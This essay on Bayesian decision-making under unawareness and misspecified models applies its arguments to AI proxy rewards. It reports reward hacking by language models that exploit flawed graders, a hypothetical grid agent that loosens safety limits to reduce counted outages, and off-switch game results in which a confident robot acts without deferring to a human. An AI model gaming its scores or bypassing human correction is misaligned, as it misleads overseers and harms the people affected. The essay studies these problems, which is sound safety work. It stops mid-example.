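# Unconceived Possibilities and the Limits of Bayesian Maximization of Proxy Rewards

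## Maximizing a proxy when the truth is not among the hypotheses

Bayesian decision theory is the standard account of choice under uncertainty. An agent (a person, a firm or a computer program) lists the ways the world might be and gives each a probability. It then works out what reward each available action would bring in each case, and takes the action with the highest average reward, weighted by probability. The list can leave out the way the world actually is. Designers of artificial intelligence often face a second difficulty. They can seldom write down the *true reward*, which is whatever they or the users want, so they give the program a *proxy reward*, a measurable score to maximize instead. When both difficulties are present, an agent can choose a disastrous action while being nearly certain that the action is good.

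An agent whose hypotheses may leave out the truth could optimize less hard, choosing an action that scores well instead of the one that scores highest. To many decision theorists, this seems confused. On their view, if the agent's probabilities cover everything it considers possible, it must expect any action short of the best to do worse, so the only way to deal with a bad model is to improve it.

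A designer who is unsure of the true reward can spread probability over many candidate rewards and have the agent maximize the average. The essay *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* gives a reason to doubt that this is safe. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If every candidate reward is not quite right, their average is not quite right either, and it is hard to see why averaging alone should make it safe to maximize. Stuart Armstrong, whose proposal prompted the essay, agreed in reply that the method needs the right reward to be among the candidates, but he thinks a massive enough set of candidates can include it.

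### Priors, updating and realizability

In *Beyond Uncertainty*, the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson describe a conservationist who wants to get rid of prickly pear, an invasive cactus. She can release a moth that may eat the cactus, or keep uprooting it by hand. Her *prior*, the set of probabilities she starts with, is 0.9 that the moth will eat the cactus and 0.1 that it will not. Suppose she values eradication at 10, a wasted release at −5 and continued uprooting at 0. Releasing the moth then has an expected reward of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−5) = 8.5, compared with 0 for uprooting, so she releases it.

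If she gathers evidence first, she revises her prior by Bayes' rule:

P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e)

The rule multiplies the probability of each hypothesis h by the probability of the evidence e if h is true, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose the moth eats cactus in a cage, and she had thought this 95% likely if it would eat cactus in the wild and 20% likely if it would not. Her probability that it would eat cactus in the wild then rises from 0.9 to about 0.98, which is her *posterior*.

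Nothing in this arithmetic touches the possibility that the moth will eat native plants and become a pest itself. Both of her cases carry the assumption that it harms nothing but cactus, so if it does harm something else, both are false. The cage trial has made her more confident and no safer. (In Australia in the 1920s the real moth did destroy the cactus. Some other imported pest controls there ended badly.)

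Her two cases make up her *hypothesis space*, the set of descriptions to which she gives any probability. *Realizability* is the assumption that the truth is in that space. Game theorists call the same property a "grain of truth", as Demski and Garrabrant (2019) note in *Embedded Agency*. If every hypothesis in the space is false, the model is *misspecified*. Demski and Garrabrant expect this to normally be the case for any real agent, because an agent that is part of the world is smaller than the world and cannot hold a complete description of it. People cope by leaving things out of their decision problems, and the statistician Leonard Savage called a problem simplified in this way a *small world*.

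### Risk, ambiguity and unawareness

A commuter has to cross a drawbridge to reach the station. If a notice tells her that the bridge is up one morning in ten, she knows the odds but not whether it will be up today. Economists call this *risk*. If she is new in town and there is no notice, she still knows that the bridge will be either up or down, but she has no good basis for a probability. This is *ambiguity*. If the clocks went forward overnight and this has not occurred to her, she can be exactly right about the bridge and still miss her train. This is *unawareness*, because she has not considered the possibility that matters.

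Svetlova and van Elst (2012), in *How is non-knowledge represented in economic theory?*, sort the economics of uncertainty into these three categories and trace the division to Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes in the 1920s and 1930s. Daniel Ellsberg gave ambiguity experimental support in 1961 by showing that people prefer to bet on an urn whose mix of coloured balls they know rather than on one whose mix they don't. By then, however, Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Savage had removed the formal difference between risk and ambiguity by inferring an agent's probabilities from the bets it would accept. The newcomer at the bridge would take a bet at some odds, so a theorist can treat her as if she had a probability, and that probability will change as she gains experience.

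The same trick does nothing for the clocks. She cannot have betting odds on a proposition that she is not considering.

Being unaware of the clock change is different from giving it a probability of zero. Holliday (2024), in *A partial-state space model of unawareness*, separates the two with a symmetry condition, under which an agent is aware of an event exactly when she is aware of its not happening. A commuter who assigns zero to the clock change has thought of it and is sure that it did not happen, while an unaware commuter has no view either way. Neither leaves the house early that morning, but a reminder affects them differently. It gives the unaware commuter a new case to add to her model, whereas the other already had the case and was certain it was false.

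What counts as unawareness depends partly on how we define it. Steele and Stefánsson define it broadly, so that an agent is unaware of a possibility unless she could factor it into the decision at hand without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. This definition covers both the forgetful commuter and early industrialists, who had no idea that burning coal might warm the planet. It suits a theory of decision because what an agent fails to consider has the same effect on her choice whatever the reason.

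Unawareness also helps explain why an agent can be confident and wrong. Holliday describes an investor who believes he knows that a firm is profitable, when in fact it is hiding its losses through a sophisticated kind of fraud he has never heard of. The firm passed his checks. None of them could have exposed this fraud, but he would have to think of this kind of fraud to notice that.

### Why hard optimization makes omissions worse

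A proxy misleads an agent only where it ranks outcomes differently from the true reward. If it halves every value, the best action stays the best. The damage comes from outcomes that the proxy ranks too high. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026), a survey of how language models exploit their training scores, gives the example of a flawed grader that awards the same mark to a valid proof and a fabricated argument. According to the survey, higher scores mostly go with better work early in training. Strong optimization then moves the model towards kinds of output that were rare in the grader's training data, where the score is a poor guide to quality. An agent that searches for the highest score will tend to find outcomes the grader overrates, because their scores are inflated, while an agent that picks at random seldom will.

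In *Better Call Reward* (2026), an experiment on legal reasoning models, the proxy rewarded surface features of the answers. Over about 15,000 scored answers, the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward fluctuated around zero. In the second half of training, the proxy reward averaged 1.02 and the true reward averaged 0.03. This is a mild case, because the true reward did not collapse.

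*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gave an early proof that leaving attributes out of a proxy can be enough to cause collapse. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so past some point more of one attribute means less of another. The person gives a machine a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes and increases with each of those. The machine then improves the proxy step by step towards the highest value the resource limit allows.

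Their first theorem is that if this process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. If an omitted attribute were still above that level, the process would not have converged, because the machine could score higher by lowering it slightly and using the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy.

The paper illustrates the model with a system that recommends videos or posts. Its designers value advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares may not exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose the four start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16, and none can fall below zero. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, it can pass through 5, 5, 5 and 5, for a total of 20, so total value rises at first.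 But the system keeps shifting resources until it reaches about 7.07, 7.07, 0 and 0, for a total of 14.1, which is worse than the start.

In that illustration the floor limits the loss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives two conditions under which the loss has no limit. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a result that is impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every level of utility, the feasible states with at least that utility form a compact set.) Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. Then for any level of utility, however bad, full optimization of the proxy ends below it. The theorem depends on every part of this setup. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the person can end up better off if the machine can hold the omitted attributes fixed, or if the person can keep replacing the proxy as the world changes.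 The theorem also covers only the end of the process and doesn't establish when gains turn into losses.

A newer result concerns how much a designer would have to specify to be safe. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, assume an agent that understands its environment perfectly and maximizes a fixed proxy over outcomes. They compare it with a policy chosen in complete ignorance, such as that of an untrained neural network, which achieves little but also lacks the skill to do much harm. They call the agent's performance catastrophic when it falls below a threshold that lies between this harmless level and the much lower one that comes from skilfully maximizing an arbitrary reward. To stay above the threshold, the proxy must carry at least

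(1 / p) × D

bits of information about the true reward. Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried, taken for the easiest outcome, and D grows with the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome. Because most particular outcomes turn out to be unreachable, the designer has to supply a long list of safe alternatives. For a coding agent the authors put the bill at perhaps millions or billions of terabytes.

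That figure depends on the strong assumption that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. The only relaxation allows blocks of outcomes with equal value. The example of the mechanism does not rely on the figure, though. An agent that runs an energy grid's software is rewarded for reducing outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits, a code change that a less competent agent probably could not have got accepted.

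Marklund and colleagues also prove that even a small amount of information about the true reward can be worth having if the agent optimizes gently enough. How gently it must optimize is a separate question. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and conclude that developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimization. But their premise also makes that conclusion difficult to apply, because developers who cannot locate the breaking point do not know where to set the limit.

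### A thousand plans

A small example lets us compare remedies numerically. An agent must choose one of 1,000 plans, where plan i has a proxy score of i/1000. The agent considers two hypotheses: that the true reward equals the score, and that the true reward is half the score. Whatever probabilities it gives them, the expected reward rises with i, so plan 1000 has the highest expected reward and the agent's uncertainty doesn't affect its choice.

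The true reward equals the score for every plan except the last. Plan 1000 also causes a harm of 20, which appears in neither hypothesis. The agent that maximizes expected reward chooses plan 1000 and gets 1 − 20 = −19, whereas plan 999 would have given it 0.999. The agent would not have discovered the harm by trying the other plans first, because all 999 give exactly the reward that the first hypothesis predicts.

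For comparison, a *base policy* (a trusted or familiar way of acting) here picks a plan uniformly at random. Its average score is 0.5005. The harm occurs one time in a thousand, which lowers the expected value by 20/1000 = 0.02, to 0.4805.

The distance between the two ways of acting has a standard measure, the *KL divergence*:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) × log [P(x) / Q(x)]

The KL divergence of P from Q is the evidence an onlooker can expect to gain, when P produces the actions, that they come from P and not Q. The maximizer always takes a plan that the base policy takes one time in a thousand, so its divergence from the base policy is log₂ 1000, or about 10 bits. The divergence of the base policy from the maximizer is infinite, because the base policy sometimes takes plans that the maximizer never takes. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) explain in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* why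 developers of language models penalize the trained model's divergence from its base policy. If the base policy is very unlikely to do something terrible, a model with a small divergence from it is very unlikely to do it either.

The result in this example depends heavily on which plan carries the harm. If the harm were equally likely to fall on any of the 1,000 plans, the maximizer's expected value would be 1 − 0.02 = 0.98, about twice the base policy's. Unforeseen harm is a reason against maximizing in particular only if it tends to occur where the proxy score is highest, as it does in the recommendation system and the energy grid.

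There are five proposed answers to this problem. An agent can start with a hypothesis space broad enough that it is certain to contain the truth. It can reserve some probability for a catch-all hypothesis that says only "something I have not thought of". It can use the model it has and expand it when it discovers a new possibility. It can practise *soft optimization*, as a quantilizer does by picking at random among the better-scoring actions of a base policy. Or it can treat its model as roughly right and choose the plan whose worst outcome across similar models is best.

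## Savage's small worlds

In his 1954 book *Foundations of Statistics*, Leonard Savage published the best-known argument that a rational agent must maximize expected reward. The second edition (Savage, 1972) also limits the theory's use, since he expected people to apply it to small worlds and could give no general rule for choosing one. Economists and philosophers still disagree about what this means for an agent whose model leaves something out.

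### States, consequences and acts

Savage's first example is about making an omelet. A man's wife has broken five good eggs into a bowl, and he offers to finish the job. A sixth egg lies beside the bowl, and it may be rotten.

| Act | The egg is good | The egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelet | no omelet, five good eggs wasted |
| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelet, saucer to wash | five-egg omelet, saucer to wash |
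| Throw it away | five-egg omelet, one good egg wasted | five-egg omelet |

The columns are *states*, descriptions of the world that leave out nothing relevant. The entries are *consequences*, anything that may happen to the person. An *act* is a function that assigns a consequence to each state, so each row is one act.

The theorem starts from the person's preferences among acts and derives the probabilities from them. Savage lays down seven postulates, which he treats as standards of consistency, much like those of logic. One requires the preferences to form a ranking, so that someone who prefers f to g and g to h does not also prefer h to f. Another, the *sure-thing principle*, concerns two acts that have the same consequences in some of the states. A person's preference between them must depend only on the remaining states. If the preferences satisfy all seven postulates, there is exactly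 one probability distribution P over the states, and a utility function u (unique apart from its zero and its unit), such that the person ranks g at least as high as f exactly when

Σ P(s) × u(g(s)) ≥ Σ P(s) × u(f(s))

Such a person acts as if maximizing expected utility, whether or not they ever calculate it. The result is about consistency and, as Binmore (2017) points out in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, leaves open how accurate the person's probabilities are. The conservationist could satisfy every postulate and still release the wrong moth because of inaccurate probabilities.

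Savage considers the objection that people may not know what their acts will lead to. For example, the man may be unsure whether one rotten egg would spoil a six-egg omelet. Savage replies by splitting each state in two, so that each of the four resulting states again determines the consequence of every act. This works for any doubt the man has, but not for a possibility that has not occurred to him.

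### Look before you leap

Savage treats a whole plan, such as breaking the egg into the bowl and having toast if it is rotten, as a single act. He sums up this approach with the proverb "look before you leap" and contrasts it with "you can cross that bridge when you come to it". Taken to its limit, "look before you leap" would require a person to choose one fully detailed policy for the rest of their life, covering every possible state of the world. Savage calls this "utterly ridiculous" because nobody could do it, and adds that nobody could even plan a picnic or play chess that way.

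Savage's solution combines the two proverbs. People cross their bridges as they come to them by confining their attention to a world small enough that they can look before they leap. Deciding on that world takes judgment and experience, and Savage doubted that anyone could state complete and precise principles for choosing it.

A small world in this sense ignores some distinctions between states but still covers every possibility. Suppose someone cares only whether the one brown egg in a dozen is rotten. "The brown egg is rotten" is a single state of the small world, but it stands for 2¹¹ = 2,048 states of the whole dozen, because each of the other eleven eggs may be good or rotten. Savage distinguishes this from dropping states altogether, which he thinks may be useful when a person regards those states as virtually impossible.

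This difference changes what the conservationist got wrong. If "the moth eats cactus" means that it eats cactus and harms nothing else, her model is false when the moth also eats native plants. In Savage's sense, the same words cover every state in which the moth eats cactus, including those in which it also eats native plants, so her model includes the truth. Her mistake is then the value of 10 she gave this case, which is correct only if the moth does no other harm.

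### How refining the states can reverse a choice

With two cases, releasing the moth had an expected value of 8.5, compared with 0 for uprooting the cactus by hand. Suppose she now splits the case in which the moth eats cactus, which had a probability of 0.9. She gives 0.7 to its eating only cactus, still worth 10, and 0.2 to its eating native plants as well, which she values at −40. Releasing the moth now has an expected value of

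0.7 × 10 + 0.2 × (−40) + 0.1 × (−5) = −1.5

and she should go on uprooting. She has not changed her mind about whether the moth eats cactus.

The reversal could not have happened if she had given the undivided case the right value to begin with. For each act, the value of a coarse state S has to be the average of the values of the finer states s inside it, weighted by their probabilities given S:

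V(S) = Σ P(s | S) × V(s)

Here that average is (7 − 8) / 0.9, or about −1.11, and with it the two-case calculation also gives −1.5. Following the philosopher James Joyce, Thoma and Weisberg (2017) note in *Risk writ large* that expected utility theory gives the same answer at every level of detail if the coarse values are averages of this kind. Someone who has thought of the finer states can work out the average, but anyone else would need to get it another way, perhaps from the record of earlier releases, which includes harms that nobody foresaw.

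Savage's framework makes the condition harder to meet, because it gives a consequence the same utility in every state. Savage illustrates the problem with Jones, who is thinking of buying a convertible. The small world treats owning the car as a definite consequence, but in the grand world it is a gamble, because its worth to Jones depends on whether he gets a long holiday somewhere warm, whether illness in the family leaves him short of money, and whether prices rise.

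Suppose Jones may choose one of two free tickets. The sun ticket wins him a convertible if the summer is sunny, and the rain ticket wins him one if it is wet. He gives a sunny summer a probability of 0.4. The car is worth 10 to him in a sunny summer and 2 in a wet one, so its average worth is 5.2. If he uses that average for both tickets, he values the sun ticket at 0.4 × 5.2 = 2.08 and the rain ticket at 0.6 × 5.2 = 3.12, so he takes the rain ticket. But the sun ticket is actually worth 0.4 × 10 = 4 to him, and the rain ticket 0.6 × 2 = 1.2.

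Now suppose he chooses correctly, and an observer who assumes that the car is always worth 5.2 tries to infer his beliefs from the bets he would accept. The observer will conclude that he gives sun a probability of 4 / 5.2, or about 0.77. Savage's formula for the inferred probability Q of a small-world event B is

Q(B) = P(B) × E(h − g | B) / E(h − g)

where h and g are a better and a worse prize. Savage proves that in any small world that satisfies the postulates, the average values of the prizes will serve as utilities. The probabilities are less well behaved. Q matches P only if learning what has happened in the small world would not change the expected difference in value between one prize and another. Savage calls a small world that passes this test a *microcosm*. One that satisfies the postulates but may fail the test is a *pseudo-microcosm*.

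Jones could safely use 0.77 and 5.2 together, since they give the correct values for both tickets. He goes wrong when he combines his real probability with an average utility. A designer who estimates probabilities from data and writes the reward separately runs the same risk.

Savage thought there was little danger of mistaking a pseudo-microcosm for a real microcosm. He was most confident about ordinary lotteries, because the numbers drawn from a drum have no bearing on what a car is worth. But he could not find a practical test that worked without knowledge of the grand world, and he took this as a reason for caution.

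### Estimates, analogies and limits

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a theory that assigns a value to any proposition, including propositions about what the agent does, by averaging over the ways the proposition could come true. It does not require a consequence to have the same value in every state. Joyce (2009), in *Evidential Decision Theory*, calls this a neat solution to the problem of small worlds. On this theory, the value the conservationist puts on releasing the moth is her estimate of the value she would reach if she could work through the grand-world problem, and her choice is as good as that estimate. Joyce thinks other theories should also handle small-world problems, and he has criticized David Lewis's causal decision theory for failing to do so. *Interventionist decision theory* (2017) proposes a variant of Lewis's theory to meet this criticism.

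Jeffrey's theory specifies what the conservationist's coarse value ought to be, but she can still get it wrong because she can average only over the possibilities she has in mind.

Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, doubts that there is a finished grand-world problem to estimate. On his account, people construct their probabilities, their preferences and the small world itself when they analyse a decision. An expected-utility analysis is then an argument by analogy, good or bad, that compares the decision to a gambler's in a pure game of chance. This seems right about the conservationist, who had no settled view on moths that eat native plants until somebody raised the matter. It also helps explain why unawareness is so damaging, since a gambler knows how many faces the die has but the conservationist doesn't know how many outcomes are possible with the moth. But whether the moth will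 eat the native plants doesn't depend on the preferences anyone has constructed, so her analysis can still be wrong about that.

The economist Ken Binmore sets a firmer limit. In *Rational Decisions in Large Worlds* (2007), he argues that Bayesian decision theory is valid only in small worlds. He uses the two proverbs to define his terms. People are in a small world if they can always look before they leap, and in a large world if there are bridges they cannot cross until they come to them. He compares economists who apply the theory everywhere to people who use Euclid's geometry for large triangles on the surface of the globe.

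As Binmore reconstructs Savage's method, a person builds her prior by imagining each course that events might take and asking what she would believe after it. Her answers will probably conflict, so she adjusts them until they are consistent. A single prior, updated by Bayes' rule, will then reproduce them all, so the rule merely saves her from remembering them. If something happens that she never considered, as in the credit crunch of 2007–2008, she has not worked out what she would believe after it. Binmore argues that she would then be foolish not to think again, and that she may reasonably end up with beliefs that Bayes' rule would not have given her.

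This is a good argument, but Binmore relies too heavily on Savage's authority for it. Savage called it ridiculous to plan a whole life at once. Binmore reports him as calling it ridiculous to apply the theory outside a small world, and Brighton and Gigerenzer (2012), in *Are rational actor models "rational" outside small worlds?*, read the passage in much the same way. Savage thought people make a small world by ignoring distinctions, whereas Binmore treats it as a kind of situation they may find themselves in. Binmore says that a game is a small world almost by definition, but Savage gives chess as an example of a problem too big to plan in full.

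Some problems are safer to simplify than others. Brighton and Gigerenzer give the example of a manufacturer who wants to make a soup can with as little tin as possible and can prove that one design is best, whereas the maker of a flight control system faces operating conditions too complex and uncertain for such a proof.

Grant and Quiggin (2008), in *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, ask when a limited model is good enough. They compare a person who considers only some events and decisions with a fully aware version of the same person, and look for conditions under which the limited person's best choice is still part of the fully aware person's best plan. Their main condition is that total utility has the form

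u = u₁ + u₂ + k × u₁ × u₂

where u₁ depends only on the events and decisions the person considers, u₂ depends only on those she leaves out, and k is a constant. Limits on k ensure that the neglected part can raise or lower the stakes of her choice but cannot reverse her ranking. If k is not zero, the events she considers must also be independent of those she neglects. Suppose a homeowner is deciding whether to buy flood insurance, and her attitude to financial risk does not depend on her wealth. She can safely ignore a possible windfall that has nothing to do with floods or with her decision.

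Grant and Quiggin call these conditions quite stringent, and the earlier examples of proxy reward don't meet them. The recommendation system's total value is a plain sum, so k is zero, but the system's choices lower the attributes its proxy leaves out. In the example of the thousand plans, the unforeseen harm occurs only if the agent picks plan 1000. In both cases, the neglected part of the value depends on the agent's decision.

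An agent cannot check this condition for possibilities it is unaware of. In Grant and Quiggin's model, it cannot even be certain that such possibilities exist, although past surprises can give it good reason to think they do.

### What follows from the caveat

Savage's caveat weakens the objection that it is confused to optimize less hard. His theorem supports maximizing expected utility in the grand world, but it supports doing so in a small world only if the coarse values and probabilities are right. An agent with good reason to doubt them can reject its highest-scoring plan without being inconsistent.

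Bordley and Hazen (1992), in *Nonlinear Utility Models Arising from Unmodelled Small World Intercorrelations*, make this point more exact by showing that Savage's axioms make it optimal to maximize expected utility in a small world only if the gambles there are independent of gambles in other small worlds. Without independence, the best rule inside the small world may instead be to trade off the average result against its variance, for example. Someone who follows such a rule may look irrational to an observer who sees only the small world, but they are still maximizing expected utility in the grand world.

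None of this determines what an agent should do when it doubts its model. As with the thousand plans, an argument for holding back needs a reason to expect harm where the score is highest, and Savage's caveat does not provide one.

Anyone who wants a rule for large worlds has to argue for it separately. Binmore suggests giving newly discovered events a lower and an upper probability instead of a single figure. Grant and Quiggin mention using several priors at once, or adding rules of thumb such as the precautionary principle. *Axiomatizing the Bayesian Paradigm in Parallel Small Worlds* describes a practical method for when experts cannot agree on some of the probabilities. Analysts fix the disputed quantities at different values in different scenarios and do a Bayesian analysis within each.

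Abandoning expected utility can also make the choice of small world matter more. Thoma and Weisberg examine the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, which allows people to give extra weight to bad outcomes. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. When the small world contains only these prizes, Buchak's theory can match this preference, scoring the certain million at 1 and the gamble at 0.9901. Thoma and Weisberg then replace each prize with a bell curve of how well the person's life might go after winning it. The certain million now scores about 0.887 and the gamble about 0.900. The theory therefore recommends the gamble, because the rest of the person's life is uncertain even after a guaranteed million.

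## Cromwell's rule and learning from a false model

Bayes' rule only moves probability among hypotheses that already have some. Experience therefore corrects an agent's wrong probabilities, but it can't add a possibility that the agent's small world leaves out. If all the hypotheses with some probability are false, more evidence can make the agent surer of one without making it more accurate.

### A prior of zero

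In 1650 Oliver Cromwell wrote to the General Assembly of the Church of Scotland, begging its members to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". The statistician Dennis Lindley named *Cromwell's rule* after this letter. The rule is to give no proposition a probability of exactly 0 or 1 unless logic alone settles it. Lindley's example was that the moon is made of green cheese. This deserves a little probability, perhaps one in a million, because if you gave it zero, even an army of astronauts returning with samples of the cheese could not change your mind. Lindley's *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics* also suggests that zero probabilities are in a sense unreasonable.

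The reason follows from Bayes' rule. If the prior probability of h is zero, then

P(h | e) = P(e | h) × 0 / P(e) = 0

however well h predicts the evidence. If every hypothesis with a positive probability rules the evidence out, P(e) is zero as well, and the rule gives 0/0, which is no guidance at all.

Evidence can make a hypothesis with a tiny prior probable, but it cannot raise a prior of zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds on a hypothesis by how much likelier the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Twenty independent pieces of evidence that each double the odds will raise a one-in-a-million hypothesis to about even odds, since 2²⁰ is a little over a million. On a logarithmic scale, each piece of evidence adds a fixed amount to the odds, and a probability of zero is infinitely far down the scale. Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* points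 out that no finite amount of evidence can cross that distance.

A small probability can also change a decision. In the example of the thousand plans, plan 1000 beats plan 999 by at most 0.001, and the unforeseen harm is 20. An agent that gave this harm a probability above 1 in 20,000 would choose plan 999.

But the agent would first have to think of the harm, and Cromwell's rule can't help with that because it applies only to hypotheses that someone can name. A commuter breaks the rule by being certain that the clocks did not change, but not by failing to consider whether they did.

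The rule also needs care when there are infinitely many hypotheses. A coin's chance of heads could be any number from 0 to 1. At most ten of these numbers can have a probability of 0.1 or more, at most a hundred can have 0.01 or more, and so on, so nearly all of them must have a probability of zero. Statisticians get round this by giving a positive probability to every interval, however narrow, which still lets the posterior close in on the true value. (A universal prior, which gives some probability to every computable hypothesis, avoids the difficulty because there are only countably many of those.)

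### The nearest false hypothesis

In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk showed that if the truth is not in the hypothesis space, then under certain conditions the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses nearest the truth. The distance from the truth to a hypothesis h is KL(truth ‖ h).

This happens because each observation x changes the log-odds of one hypothesis h₁ over another h₂ by log [h₁(x) / h₂(x)]. The average change, when the truth generates the observations, is

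KL(truth ‖ h₂) − KL(truth ‖ h₁)

which is positive if h₁ is nearer. Over enough observations the average wins out over chance, and the odds on h₁ grow exponentially.

Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time, and an agent watching it allows only two possibilities, a 40% chance of heads or a 90% chance. Each head multiplies the odds on 90% by 0.9/0.4 = 2.25, and each tail divides them by 6. In natural logarithms, a head adds 0.811 and a tail subtracts 1.792, so the average change per toss is

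0.7 × 0.811 − 0.3 × 1.792 ≈ 0.030

The distance from the truth is about 0.154 for the 90% hypothesis and 0.184 for the 40% hypothesis, the same difference of 0.030. If the agent starts with even odds, its expected log-odds after 1,000 tosses are about 30, or odds of about 10¹³ to 1 in favor of the 90% hypothesis, which is false.

After 1,000 tosses, chance still leads the agent to favour 40% instead in about one run in five, usually with great confidence. After 10,000 tosses, this happens in fewer than one run in a hundred.

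Now someone offers the agent tickets at 0.80 each that pay 1 if the next toss lands heads. An agent that is nearly certain of the 90% hypothesis values a ticket at about 0.90, so it buys. The ticket is really worth 0.70, so the agent loses 0.10 a time on average. It keeps buying despite these losses, because each tail only shifts belief from the 90% hypothesis towards the 40% one, which fits the tosses even worse. As long as more than about 69% of the tosses are heads, the odds on 90% keep rising. A coin with a 90% chance of heads would give about 100 tails in 1,000 tosses, and the agent has seen about 300. A simple check of fit would reveal this mismatch, but Bayes' rule doesn't include one.

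Real statistical models can go wrong in the same way when someone bets on them. *What's wrong with Bayes* (2019), a post on a statistics blog, considers an estimate one standard error above zero, which is hard to tell from noise. With a prior that makes every effect size equally likely, the posterior probability that the effect is positive is 84%. Anyone who trusts this figure should offer 5 to 1 odds that the effect is positive. The post concludes that no model is perfect, and that pushing a model hard magnifies its flaws until the inferences are ridiculous.

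Beliefs may never settle if two hypotheses are equally close to the truth. Suppose the coin is fair, but the agent considers only a one-third or a two-thirds chance of heads possible. Each head doubles the odds in favor of two thirds and each tail halves them, so the odds depend only on how far heads are ahead of tails. That lead is a random walk, which keeps returning to zero but also strays further and further in both directions. After 10,000 tosses, there is about a 93% chance that the agent is more than 99.9% sure of one of the hypotheses. Which one it favors is a matter of chance, and it will eventually become just as sure of the other.

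### Updating less strongly

Even Berk's modest guarantee can fail in ordinary problems. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) describes a Bayesian program that fits a curve to data. About half the data points scatter around a flat line at zero, and the rest all lie at a single point on the line. The program gives the flat line a substantial prior probability. Its hypotheses are false only in assuming that the amount of scatter is the same everywhere.

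As the data accumulate, the posterior moves to more and more complicated curves, which predict badly, instead of settling on the line, even though the line belongs to the hypothesis nearest the truth. The points that lie exactly on the line cause this. The posterior stays spread over many curves, and a mixture of curves can give the data a higher probability than the best single hypothesis does, even when the mixture predicts the actual values poorly.

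Grünwald and van Ommen's repair is to weaken the evidence by raising its likelihood to a power η, called the *learning rate*:

P(h | e) is proportional to P(e | h)^η × P(h)

With η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with η = 0 the agent never learns. Their SafeBayes method chooses η from the data. At each of several learning rates, it predicts every data point from the ones before it. It scores each rate by the average loss of single hypotheses drawn from the posterior, so a rate doesn't score better just because a mixture of hypotheses outperforms its members. It then keeps the rate with the lowest total loss. In an example with 100 data points and polynomial curves, SafeBayes chose a rate of about 0.4 and predicted very well. Across the experiments it did much better than standard Bayes when the model was wrong and hardly worse when it was right. Grünwald and van Ommen leave open how often real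 data cause this kind of failure.

An agent that learns more slowly does not necessarily act more cautiously. Suppose the agent with the coin uses a learning rate of 0.1. When it considers its two hypotheses equally likely, it values a ticket at 0.65 and refuses to pay 0.80. It will buy once it is more than 80% sure of the 90% hypothesis, which at the average rate of learning takes about 460 tosses instead of 46. From then on it buys every ticket it can, just as the ordinary Bayesian does. With the thousand plans, the learning rate makes no difference, because both hypotheses rank plan 1000 first.

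SafeBayes lowers the learning rate substantially only when the posterior fails to concentrate. The coin agent's posterior eventually concentrates on a wrong hypothesis.

### Learning the reward from a person

An agent can also learn about the true reward by treating what people do as evidence of what they want. Designers hope that uncertainty about the reward will make such an agent accept correction. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes this idea as a game between a robot and a human. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human, but only the human knows U. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

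A rational human allows the action exactly when U is positive. Suppose the robot thinks U is 10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. If it acts at once, it expects 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. If it waits, the human will stop the bad action, so it expects 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse with a rational human, and that it is strictly better if the robot gives some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative. Waiting helps because the human's decision reveals whether U is positive, and the robot can get this information only by leaving the switch alone.

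The robot has less incentive to wait as it becomes more confident. If the probability that U is 10 rises to 0.99, acting at once is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9. If the human also makes the wrong decision 5% of the time, waiting is worth about 9.4, so the robot acts without asking. With the same human and the original probability of 0.9, waiting is still better, at 8.45 against 7. Sometimes we want a robot to act without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. But they also warn designers that a robot that is too confident in its estimates will be hard to correct, while one that is not confident enough will be ineffective.

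Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, reach a similar result for robots that learn from a person's stated preferences. If the person is only boundedly rational, the robot will stay under supervision only if it models its uncertainty about what the person wants, rather than relying on a single best guess. They also show that a person can look irrational to the robot simply because she can't compare two options and so chooses differently between them on different days.

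A robot may have good reason not to wait even if its model is correct and the human is perfectly rational. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, let each side know something that the other doesn't. An assistant has code for deleting files. It knows whether the code suits version 1 or version 2 of the operating system, and only the user knows which version is running. The four combinations are equally likely, and the payoffs from running the code are:

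| Version running | Code for version 1 | Code for version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2 | −1 | +5 |

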